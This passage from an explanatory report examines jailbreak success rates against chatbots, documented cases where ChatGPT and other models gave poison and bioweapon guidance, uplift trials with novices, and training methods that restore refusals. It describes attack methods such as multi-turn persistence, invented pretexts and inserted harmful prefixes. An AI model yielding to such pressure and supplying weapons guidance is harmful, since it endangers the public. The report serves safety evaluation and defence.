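Even so, the result complicates any explanation based only on human feedback. If both settings use the same trained weights, they share the same preference training, and the way the model produced its answer accounted for about half of the successful attacks. Users may not know which setting is in use, because the business running a chatbot can choose it. Help Net Security describes the setting without reasoning as the default. Conley and Chang argue that developers should publish how such settings affect safety, as they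 already do for performance.

### Limits of the Cisco figures

The tests behind the table covered many kinds of prohibited content, including hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, so none of the rates is specific to weapons. Results varied greatly by subject. Across all 15 models, multi-turn attacks succeeded in 61.33% of attempts about murder and 3.70% of attempts about bomb threats (2 of 54).

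Breaking the results down by model and subject doesn't help much, because most combinations had only five attacks. If a model resisted all five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%. Conley and Chang warn against treating results from such small groups as reliable estimates of how a model handles a particular harm.

The prompts also make the overall rates a poor guide to ordinary use. Cisco's team combined broad coverage with prompts that often succeed, and deliberately made some of the sensitive subjects difficult. A model could fail 25% of these tests but a much smaller share of the harmful requests it receives from the public.

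Cisco also tested the models without the instructions, content filters and other controls that a company may add when it turns a model into a product. This matters especially for biological weapons, because several companies use safeguard classifiers on that subject. A consumer chatbot could therefore be considerably harder to defeat than the same model tested alone.

Cisco has a commercial interest in the results because it sells AI Defense. IT Brew reported that the company used this product's assessment tool in the earlier study of open-weight models. The figures could still be right, but Cisco chose the prompts, ran the attacks and defined success, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

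Some press coverage dropped these qualifications. The headline of The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* also gave attack success rates as high as 88%. That figure is for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, and it covers all the prohibited content in the multi-turn tests, not just biological weapons. The article also reports that Cisco researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, which shows that these failures can happen but not how often they do.

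SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) wrongly reported that success rates climbed sharply for every model. They fell for all three Nova models.

### One known prompt against several OpenAI models

NBC News published the results of tests specific to weapons in October 2025. Reporters used a publicly documented jailbreak prompt on OpenAI's o4-mini, GPT-5 mini and two open-weight gpt-oss models. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1238*, all four produced detailed instructions for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

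The full GPT-5 model declined in all 20 tests, according to the NBC article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Twenty tests are too few to rule out occasional failures with that prompt, and they are weak evidence about other prompts. GPT-5 also routes some queries to other models, according to the article, so a refusal from the main model in a test doesn't guarantee that every ChatGPT user would have received one.

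In these tests, the reporters checked whether OpenAI had protected each model against a technique that was already public, not whether a model would give way under repeated pressure in a conversation. The results varied by model, so a user could get instructions from GPT-5 mini and a refusal from GPT-5 with the same prompt.

The results also don't show that the instructions would have worked. OpenAI had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the training data for the two gpt-oss models, so their agreeing to help may be a particularly weak sign of danger.

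### How long experts need to defeat a system

A success rate depends heavily on which attacks a tester tries. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports a different measure, the time its experts need to find an attack that works. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute describes finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested.

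The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse. An expert needed about ten minutes to get past the first system's safeguards, using a publicly known vulnerability. The second took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and the expert had to develop a new technique. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

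This is better evidence on weapons than Cisco's overall rates, since the tests concerned biological misuse and covered systems with their safeguards in place. Because those safeguards were in place, the tests don't show how much of the improvement came from the model's own refusals. The institute credits several additions, including safety training that uses reasoning, real-time monitoring and faster fixes for known weaknesses.

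The fortyfold figure also compares only two unnamed systems, so it isn't an average rate of progress for the industry. It measures the time it takes to discover a technique, which can be much longer than the time it takes to use it. If the expert who found a technique shared it, someone else might be able to use it in minutes, unless the company had already fixed the weakness.

Progress was uneven across subjects and systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) said that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies also said that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Anyone who downloads a model can switch off the safeguards around it, and its developer can't fix the copies already in circulation. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without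 a jailbreak.

The institute reports that the prohibited information it extracted with universal jailbreaks was nearly as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. This is a stronger result than showing that the model stopped refusing, but it doesn't establish that the answers would lead to real harm. The institute cautions that its comparison of expert time doesn't measure whether a novice could understand or use the information.

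### Whether more capable models resist better

The UK institute found little relation between how capable a model is and how well it resists manipulation. It compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition on the security of AI agents. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

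Some of Cisco's results fit the conclusion that general ability does not by itself make a model more resistant. The full GPT-5.4 model had a multi-turn attack success rate of 24.68%, about twice the rates of its Mini and Nano versions. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 16.20%, up from 11.16% for Opus 4.5. A larger model may also be better at completing the harmful task once it stops refusing, which could raise its measured success rate even if it refused just as often as a smaller one.

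Conley and Chang cite Ren and colleagues, who found that scores on many common safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability, while resistance to attacks that adapt to the model is less closely tied to capability. A company could therefore release a more capable model and report better scores on a fixed set of safety questions, yet have made little progress against a persistent attacker.

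These findings support Wei and colleagues' argument that scale alone won't fix failures of safety training, but they don't show that capability is irrelevant. The 10% figure averages over many kinds of malicious request, while companies concentrate their strongest defences on a few subjects, such as biological weapons. If a developer protects its most capable model most heavily, capability and resistance could be strongly linked on those subjects even if they aren't elsewhere.

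### What developers and testers report about newer models

Companies publish their own test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes two jailbreak tests that the company ran on the model without the safeguards used in production.

The first test used a fixed set of hostile prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI reports high refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra and lower ones for two earlier models. This comparison favours the newer model because automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to produce training data, to check whether the improvement extended beyond familiar attacks.

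The second test is more relevant to persistence. Automated attackers conversed with the model and adapted to its answers. OpenAI judged whether each answer could meaningfully help with the harmful request. When the attackers were allowed ten attacks, for example, the model succeeded only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too, and its training hadn't included these attackers.

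In October, OpenAI extended GPT-6 to more users with two further models, described in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn published some of the figures in 鲍's article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. On prompts about severe biological and chemical threats, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.980 for safe refusal, compared with 0.954 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, the scores were 0.971 and 0.945.

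The share of unsatisfactory answers fell by more than half on the severe prompts, from 4.6% to 2.0%, and by almost half on the dual-use ones, from 5.5% to 2.9%. Both new models also resisted multi-turn attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget tested. But the biological and chemical scores come from a separate test, so they don't show how often a persistent user would obtain weapon instructions.

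Resistance can also get worse from one version to the next. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had lost some resistance to jailbreaks. It then adjusted which high-risk requests the models would refuse, which Mowshowitz describes as a partial fix in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, received several versions of the model with different safeguards to test. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of requests on one set of hazardous biology tasks. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all requests in the same kind of test.

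SecureBio told OpenAI about the problem on 30 October. A week later, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Versions with full production safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the early failure probably would not have reached ordinary users, but it left the system relying on the classifiers alone.

In some of the cases not counted in the 2.1% figure, the early version replaced the dangerous part of the task with something harmless and then continued. SecureBio judged that this reduced the direct risk, although some of the help could still be applied to a harmful purpose. A test that counts only refusals can't distinguish this behaviour from full compliance.

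SecureBio's results also show that refusal rates can vary widely between versions of a model that know about the same amount. Four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards scored between about 59% and 62% on a test of practical virology knowledge, excluding questions they refused. Human experts scored 21.6%. The versions' refusal rates on the hazardous tasks ranged from almost zero to 100%. SecureBio tested whether the model would take on a task, not whether it would keep refusing a user who continued to ask.

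### Which comparisons are legitimate

Two models can be compared fairly when they are tested with the same attacks, judging rules and layers of protection. Cisco's multi-turn rates broadly meet this standard for the 15 models it tested, but they are not rates for weapons requests or for finished products. Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn rates are less comparable with each other because the attacks differ.

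Comparisons within one model are better for finding causes than comparisons between different models. The two settings of Grok 4.1 Fast differ in far fewer ways than Grok and Gemini do, and SecureBio's versions of GPT-6.2 Astra share the same underlying model. OpenAI's multi-turn comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessors is also reasonable, since all of them faced the same kind of attacker. OpenAI's fixed set of prompts is a weaker basis for measuring progress, because the attackers designed them to defeat the older models.

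Attack success rates from different testers can't be combined into a ranking, even when they tested the same model. *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*, by D'Angelo of Promptfoo, reported that one type of multi-turn attack succeeded 78.5% of the time against GPT-5.2, in an evaluation that Promptfoo's own testing tool ran in about 30 minutes. Cisco used different attacks and reported a rate of 23.50% for the same model. Comparing Promptfoo's figure with Cisco's 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro would wrongly suggest that the two models were about equally vulnerable.

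System cards need the same caution. OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different cards, because its policies, test questions and judging methods change over time. Comparisons between companies are harder still. The developer of the open-weight Beam model counts any attempt to answer the more harmful requests as a failure, whereas OpenAI, in its multi-turn test, considers whether an answer could meaningfully help.

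Identical percentages can describe very different models. Suppose one company reports that its model resisted 95% of individual attacks, and another reports that its model had a 95% chance of resisting ten attacks in a row. If the attacks are independent, the second model resists about 99.5% of individual attacks, so it fails about a tenth as often as the first.

The published outside comparisons also don't cover the newest models. The 15 models Cisco tested don't include GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4, and the UK institute's report covers models released up to October 2025. To rank the newest models on weapons requests, one tester would have to run the same long conversations against all of them, once with each company's safeguards on and once with them off.

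## What real users and experts obtained, and whether it was accurate

Ordinary users, outside experts and professional testers have obtained detailed guidance on poisons and biological weapons from chatbots, and specialists judged some of it accurate. These cases show that safeguards fail in real use, but the published accounts rarely include how often the chatbot refused first. They also don't establish whether the guidance would help anyone cause harm, which several research groups have studied in controlled trials.

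### The Wall Street Journal investigation

On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it in the summer of 2025. Some got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons.

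The Journal's sources included current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, reads the article as strongly implying that these were real uses of ChatGPT and not safety exercises. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter. Readers can't tell how many exchanges they judged this way.

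"Hundreds" is therefore the number of people who asked, and it is unknown how many received dangerous answers. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) gave the impression that all these users had received workable answers. In a more careful Korean newspaper account, *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”*, 이 (2026) notes that users didn't all get the same level of detail and that the exact number of cases is undisclosed.

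OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't notify the authorities, and US law doesn't require it to. The company told the Journal that it refers such queries to law enforcement when it considers them a credible, real-world danger. It also said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates the models before release, and can detect and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information.

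The users' intentions are mostly unknown. One reportedly suggested that a poison might be used against family members, but nobody has reportedly confirmed whether the users were preparing crimes or testing what the chatbot would do. Similar questions could have come from a curious teenager, a novelist or a poisoner.

It is also unknown how many users had to persist. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's own tests had shown by 2024 that extended questioning could lead ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance, so the company had reason to expect that persistence would sometimes work. Some of the users described in the 2026 reports invented a story to justify their request, and OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards against this. Others may have received an answer the first time they asked. These would be different kinds of failure, and only answers obtained through persistence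 would show a refusal giving way under sustained pressure.

### OpenAI's changing risk rating

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it rated the reasoning version "High" for biological and chemical capability as a precaution. The Decoder reports that employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. OpenAI later gave the GPT-5.6 family a "High" rating.

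A capability rating is a judgement about what a model could help someone do, so lowering it doesn't show that the model became better or worse at refusing. The change could still affect users, because OpenAI's rules require additional safeguards for models rated "High". The press accounts don't explain why the company changed its assessment or whether it removed any protection as a result.

The version of GPT-5 that answered may have mattered more than the rating. ChatGPT sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to the reasoning model. In OpenAI's own tests with known jailbreaks, the fast model gave unsafe answers to 5.2% of prompts about violence and the reasoning model to 0.1%. For non-violent crime, the rates were 6.6% and 0.5%. The formal "High" rating applied to the reasoning model, the more resistant of the two. The test prompts weren't specifically about weapons, and it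 isn't clear from the press accounts which version the users reached.

### Scientists who probed the chatbots

In April 2026, the New York Times described scientists who had deliberately looked for dangerous answers. One was David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University. An AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its release, and one evening in the summer of 2025 the chatbot explained how to plan a massacre, according to *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), The Star's reprint of the article.

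In *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, Dance reports that the MIT genetic engineer Kevin Esvelt shared some of his chatbot conversations and withheld others he considered too dangerous. In the ones he shared, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude provided information relevant to biological attacks. He sometimes invented a reason for asking, but more often posed as a version of himself, a scientist interested in virology.

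In an earlier demonstration, in 2023, Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help assembling a pathogen that could cause mass death, and it gave accurate instructions. A colleague then took the unassembled biological pieces to a White House meeting on biological risks. Unlike a transcript alone, this showed that someone could act on part of the advice, but that person was an expert who could recognise a wrong answer and knew what to ask next.

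Experts can best judge whether an answer is accurate, but their success is weak evidence about what a novice would obtain. Specialists' questions already contain knowledge, and technical language may make a request look like legitimate research. A novice who received the same answer might be unable to tell the correct steps from the errors. The research network GNET reports that experts found technical inaccuracies in one answer of several thousand words that resembled a laboratory protocol.

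Developers responded that many of the tests used older models and that newer ones would refuse some of the most serious prompts. They also denied that the examples would "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm. Testers could check the claim about refusals by repeating the conversations on newer models, but checking the claim about harm would require a trial with untrained people.

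Esvelt, who has consulted for OpenAI and Anthropic, also pointed out a limit on which of these failures companies can repair: "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix". If this is right, a model's refusals will be most reliable for dangers that an expert has already described to the company. That pattern would be another example of the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues proposed.

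### Biological misuse that Anthropic blocked

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, covers real misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It spans seven areas, including cyberattacks, scams and biological misuse. The biological cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved the more capable Fable or Mythos models.

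The 154-page report contains five biological case studies, and Anthropic responded by banning accounts and strengthening its safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that users had got around controls that block access from certain regions and had tried to hide the purpose of their research.

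Anthropic's systems blocked a user's request for help writing a grant application for research that would alter a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Such a request looks very different from a novice asking for a recipe, and scientists write similar applications for legitimate research. One expert quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) warned that bad actors could "hide in plain sight" behind seemingly legitimate research.

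The cases are therefore mainly evidence about concealment. A user who hides a project's purpose may never trigger a refusal. Better resistance to repeated requests wouldn't stop such a user, because the model would first have to recognise the danger. The cases also don't show whether the models' own refusals worked, since a company's "systems" can include safeguard classifiers and human investigators.

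### Why these cases give no failure rate

One authentic transcript is enough to disprove a claim that a chatbot always refuses. It can also reveal a weakness that a company's tests missed, as Esvelt's conversations may have done. But to calculate how often refusals fail, researchers would need to know how many people made comparable requests and what each received.

Suppose OpenAI had identified 300 users who asked about weapons or poisons, and 30 of them had received dangerous detail. If those 300 were the only people who asked, one in ten would have succeeded. If another 29,700 people had asked, been refused and gone unnoticed by reviewers, the rate would be one in a thousand. The true rate could also be higher than one in ten, because people who disguised their requests well enough to get an answer may have escaped detection.

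The selection is even stronger in the other two sets of cases. Newspapers publish the most alarming transcripts that experts give them, and Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. A count of blocked attempts also leaves out any that succeeded unnoticed. NBC News made a known number of attempts in its tests of OpenAI's models, but it used one published technique, so its results can't show how often ordinary users succeed either.

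OpenAI and Anthropic could learn much more from their stored conversations by measuring the time to the first unsafe answer, as Salmani and Lewis recommend for simulated conversations. That would help separate people who persisted after a refusal from those who were never refused.

### Willing answers and useful ones

The experts who reviewed the Journal's exchanges judged accuracy by reading, but large tests rely on automated graders. To make graders less likely to mistake a willing answer for a useful one, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* introduced a set of 313 prohibited requests and a scoring method. The grader records whether the model refused, then rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is:

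score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2) / 8

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, so every refusal scores zero. An answer rated 5 for both specificity and convincingness scores 1. An answer that complies but offers only persuasive generalities might get 5 for convincingness and 1 for specificity, for a score of 0.5. A grader that checks only for refusals would count the same answer as a complete success.

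StrongREJECT also tested 37 jailbreaks on a model that hardly ever refused. Because there were almost no refusals to overcome, a lower score meant that the jailbreak had made the answer worse. Jailbreaks that were better at overcoming refusals in other models tended to reduce answer quality more. Some published attack success rates had therefore counted answers of little use as successes.

The method still can't establish that an answer is correct, because "convincing" describes only how the answer appears to the grader. A fluent answer with a fatal error could receive full marks. The name StrongReject can also mislead. OpenAI's test of that name in the GPT-5 system card combines known jailbreaks with the company's own grading, which records only whether an answer broke OpenAI's policy. That is a reasonable way to measure safety, but it doesn't show how useful the unsafe answers were.

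Nikolić and colleagues measured correctness directly and called the loss the jailbreak tax. It is the share of a model's original accuracy that disappears in the answers a jailbreak obtains:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly and a jailbreak reduces this to 60%, the jailbreak tax is 25%. Refusals don't count as wrong answers, so a jailbreak that rarely succeeds can still have a low tax. Tests by Zhu and colleagues suggest that the tax falls as models improve, which makes poor answers a less dependable protection.

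Plain persistence may reduce the accuracy of a model's answers especially little. Many jailbreaks disguise the request or give the model extra work, and both can interfere with the answer, while a persistent user can keep the question clear. This is a conjecture, because the measurements come from deliberate jailbreak techniques and mostly from questions with short answers.

Small losses in accuracy also matter more in long procedures. If a procedure has ten steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, all ten will be right about 90% of the time. At 95% per step, the chance falls to about 60%, and at 90% to about 35%. This assumes the errors are independent and one error ruins the result. Users may do much better if they can recognise what went wrong, describe it and ask for a correction.

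### Trials with novices

Researchers measure uplift by comparing the results of people who have access to a model with those of people who have only ordinary resources, usually the internet. Such a trial reflects the effects of the model's mistakes, the participants' misunderstandings and the information they could have found elsewhere, which a transcript can't capture.

Trials of written work have found large effects. For its 2025 system card on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked people with little relevant training to plan how someone might acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored an average of 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic had removed the model's safeguards for this trial, so it measured how much the model could help if its refusals failed completely. Anthropic then released the model with stronger protections against weapons misuse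 and called this a precaution.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) across eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. They had up to 13 hours for the longest set. On three of the four sets with expert scores, the assisted novices did better than experts using the internet. The models alone often did better than the assisted novices, so the participants weren't getting the most out of them.

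That study also provides some of the little evidence on whether safeguards hindered participants. Of those with model access, 89.6% reported little difficulty obtaining information that could have both legitimate and harmful uses. This figure reflects their experience and isn't a count of refusals. They were also answering test questions, many of which a model might reasonably treat as ordinary science. The figure suggests that refusals did little to limit help with sensitive biology, but it doesn't show how the models would have responded to an open request for help making a weapon.

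*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a less dramatic result from laboratory work. In the study, 153 novices were randomly assigned to work with or without language models on laboratory tasks that resembled steps in working with viruses. Both groups could use the internet. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

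The models may still have helped with individual tasks, since the assisted group had a higher success rate in four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of assisted participants (53) succeeded, compared with 55.3% of unassisted ones (42). If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

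So few participants finished the whole series that the trial could have missed an important effect. Even if ten assisted participants had finished and only five unassisted ones, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The result is still evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not reliably turn a novice into a competent virologist within weeks.

The UK AI Security Institute's own studies had more worrying results. Non-experts who used models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those who used only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute checked feasibility in a real laboratory. It also reported that novices with a model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that models were significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts in working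 out why an experiment had failed.

Transformer's account doesn't include the number of participants or the success rate without a model, so "five times" is hard to interpret. It could mean a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%. A feasible plan also still has to be carried out. The findings are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues if models help novices much more with planning than with hands-on work, although the institute's laboratory results suggest that this gap may be closing.

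All of these trials used models from 2025 or earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra has since far outscored human experts in SecureBio's tests of practical virology. A new trial could find a larger benefit, particularly if participants can show a model what is happening in the laboratory and get advice as they work.

### Available information or tailored guidance

One response to the Journal's investigation is that chatbots tell people little they couldn't find in a library. Pearl argues that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models, and that most of the help chatbots have allegedly given violent people so far has been general advice and encouragement. In one reported case, militants asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for an attack. Pearl thinks a good book on the subject would probably have served them as well.

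The trials test the argument that chatbots only repeat what is easy to find, because their comparison groups could use the internet. If that argument were right, people with a model should have done about as well as those without one, but in the written tasks they did far better. A novice may not know which public facts matter, where to look for them or which of two conflicting sources to trust. A chatbot can select the information and fit it to the user's situation.

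The laboratory trial supports a narrower version of Pearl's argument. Lack of information wasn't the only obstacle for the novices, and better answers didn't clearly help more of them complete the whole series of tasks. Experts quoted in coverage of the New York Times investigation similarly said that chatbots alone don't make complex biological weapons easy to produce.

People with more skill may benefit in other ways. Some specialists thought chatbots could be especially dangerous when trained scientists use them, according to Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told the Journal that a terrorist group with its own experts might use a model to analyse failed experiments and improve the next attempt. The UK institute's finding about troubleshooting makes this plausible.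 The trials described here recruited novices, so they can't show how much such a group would benefit.

Uplift is connected to sustained pressure because tailored help usually takes a conversation. A user who reports a problem and asks what to do next makes the advice more useful, and also lengthens the exchange and builds on the model's earlier concessions. A single answer obtained by luck gives less of this help. For a difficult project, the user would need the model to keep cooperating, so a model that went back to refusing after one mistake could still prevent much of the harm.

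Most of the questions in the Journal's investigation were about poisons, while the trials concentrated on biology, mostly viruses. Someone who wants to poison one person doesn't have to grow cells or complete a long series of laboratory tasks, so the novices' failures in the laboratory offer little reassurance about poisoning. A short, accurate answer might be enough, and no trial described here measured how much a chatbot would add to what a would-be poisoner could already find.

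## What happens when the training is changed

Each explanation for failed refusals implies a change to training that should help, such as training the later words of an answer if training mainly affects the opening words, or adding long conversations to the training data if they are too unfamiliar to the model. Researchers can test an explanation by making the change and comparing the resulting model with one that received ordinary safety training on the same requests. Without that comparison, the improvement might come simply from training on more refusals.

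### Returning to a refusal partway through an answer

The probability that a model gives a complete harmful answer is the chance that it starts one multiplied by the chance that it then finishes. Safety training can make this probability tiny by reducing only the chance of starting. If a model starts a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and always finishes it, the risk is 0.1%, but the risk rises to 100% in any context that gets the answer started.

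Qi and colleagues, who had identified shallow alignment, tried to reduce the second number. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples, each containing a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained it to refuse immediately, and otherwise they gave it the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to switch to the refusal. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers.

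| Test | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for effective wording (two sets of requests) | 36.5%, 65.6% | 18.4%, 19.0% |
| Many answers sampled with varied settings (two sets of requests) | 54.9%, 84.3% | 11.3%, 1.0% |

Retraining lowered the quality of the model's answers only slightly. A judge preferred the original model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time, and the retrained model's answers 49.5% of the time.

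The sampling test is the most relevant to repeated requests, because a user who keeps asking also gets many answers. The large improvement on this test fits the idea that some attempts succeed only because an answer happens to start without a refusal. However, Qi and colleagues compared the retrained model with the original, so extra practice at refusing could have contributed to the improvement.

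Lyu and colleagues made the missing comparison by training one copy of the same model on ordinary refusals to the 256 instructions and another to recover from harmful beginnings. When an answer started with 25 to 100 harmful tokens, the first copy failed 75.3% to 84.3% of the time and the second 3.8% to 20.9%. Practice at recovering therefore reduced the failures, which is good evidence that ordinary training leaves the later part of an answer poorly protected.

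Lyu and colleagues also found that protecting the beginning of a response isn't enough, because a model could start with a proper refusal and still continue a harmful passage that the researchers had inserted further on. Their own training method tries inserting such a passage at 32 positions in each refusal. It picks the one where the model is most likely to continue the harmful content instead of refusing, and trains the model to return to the refusal from there.

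This method cut the failure rate on inserted passages to between 2.7% and 5.9%, compared with 18.4% to 34.3% for the copy trained only on harmful beginnings. The advantage also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. But when the harmful text came at the very start of an answer, Gemma failed 13.8% to 29.2% of the time with the new method and 7.1% to 22.6% with the older one.

The main tests counted a failure whenever the next 50 tokens contained no stock refusal phrase. That measure favours models trained to produce those phrases, and it doesn't show whether answers without them were usable. Lyu and colleagues included ordinary instructions in the training to preserve usefulness but report no usefulness score.

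A second repair by Qi and colleagues also supports the diagnosis. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a harmless summarising task, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they discouraged changes to the first five tokens of an answer during training, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model learned to summarise almost as well. The restriction reduced performance more on a mathematics task, where accuracy was 37.4% with it and 41.7% without it.

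These experiments all concern single answers. A model that learns to recover within an answer might still not recover from a concession it made two messages earlier.

### Training on whole conversations

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, used reinforcement learning to train models on conversations of up to seven turns, half of them harmful and half harmless. At each turn, the model writes a line assessing what the user really wants, then a one-word decision, and then the reply. The researchers rewarded only the final turn.

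Two rewards were tried. The first is a simple rule that checks whether the model decided to refuse in a harmful conversation or comply in a harmless one. The second uses a classifier to judge the reply itself, and lets the model redirect the user as a third option. Neither reward depends on people's preferences between answers.

The researchers also trained copies of the models on the same conversations using older methods, including direct preference optimisation. The table shows the share of safe answers on five multi-turn test sets and on the hardest of those sets, which people wrote by hand. It also shows the over-refusal rate on two sets of harmless requests.

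| Model and training | Safe, average of five sets | Safe, human-written attacks | Over-refusal, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0%, 30.0% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 69.4% | 46.7% | 10.4%, 34.4% |
| Instruction to assess and decide, no training | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0%, 33.8% |
| Assess and decide, rule as reward | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4%, 54.4% |
| Assess and decide, classifier as reward | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6%, 50.0% |
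| Qwen3 8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2%, 15.6% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 80.2% | 53.6% | 26.0%, 39.4% |
| Instruction to assess and decide, no training | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8%, 37.9% |
| Assess and decide, rule as reward | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4%, 56.8% |
| Assess and decide, classifier as reward | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8%, 42.6% |

Even the older preference method made both models safer once its training data included harmful conversations. In Llama, the safe rate rose by 9.5 points with little extra over-refusal. This result supports mismatched generalisation, the idea that refusals fail partly because safety training rarely covers long conversations. It also counts against blaming preference training itself. Imitation training on the same conversations gave a higher safe rate than direct preference optimisation in Llama (75.9%) and a lower one in Qwen (59.9%).

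The remaining failures also suggest that training works best against the kinds of attack it includes. With the rule as reward, both models gave safe answers at least 97% of the time on the two test sets that used the same kinds of attack as the training data. On the human-written attacks, which were not in the training data, the rates were 58.5% and 75.2%. Those attacks may also have been harder because people are better attackers than programs. The models were at least 96% safe on two other sets with unfamiliar attacks, so some of the learning did carry over.

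The training that made the models safer also made them refuse too many harmless requests. With the rule as reward, both models refused more than half of the harmless requests in the harder set. General knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed, but those tests don't use the chat format in which the models had learned to refuse, so much of any harm to usefulness would not show up in them. On a test of conversation quality scored from 1 to 10, Llama's score fell from 6.20 to 5.86 with the rule and to 5.21 with the classifier, while Qwen's improved.

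Ma and colleagues say their method uses shallow alignment. An early decision steers the rest of the answer, so they train the model to make that decision explicitly. When they replaced the decision with a refusal, even the untrained models replied safely every time. When they replaced it with a decision to comply, the trained models still gave far more safe replies than the untrained ones, so the training had also changed the replies themselves. When harmful text followed a decision to refuse, the trained Llama model resisted much better than the untrained one, but the trained Qwen model had only a slight advantage.

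### Judging the answer instead of the request

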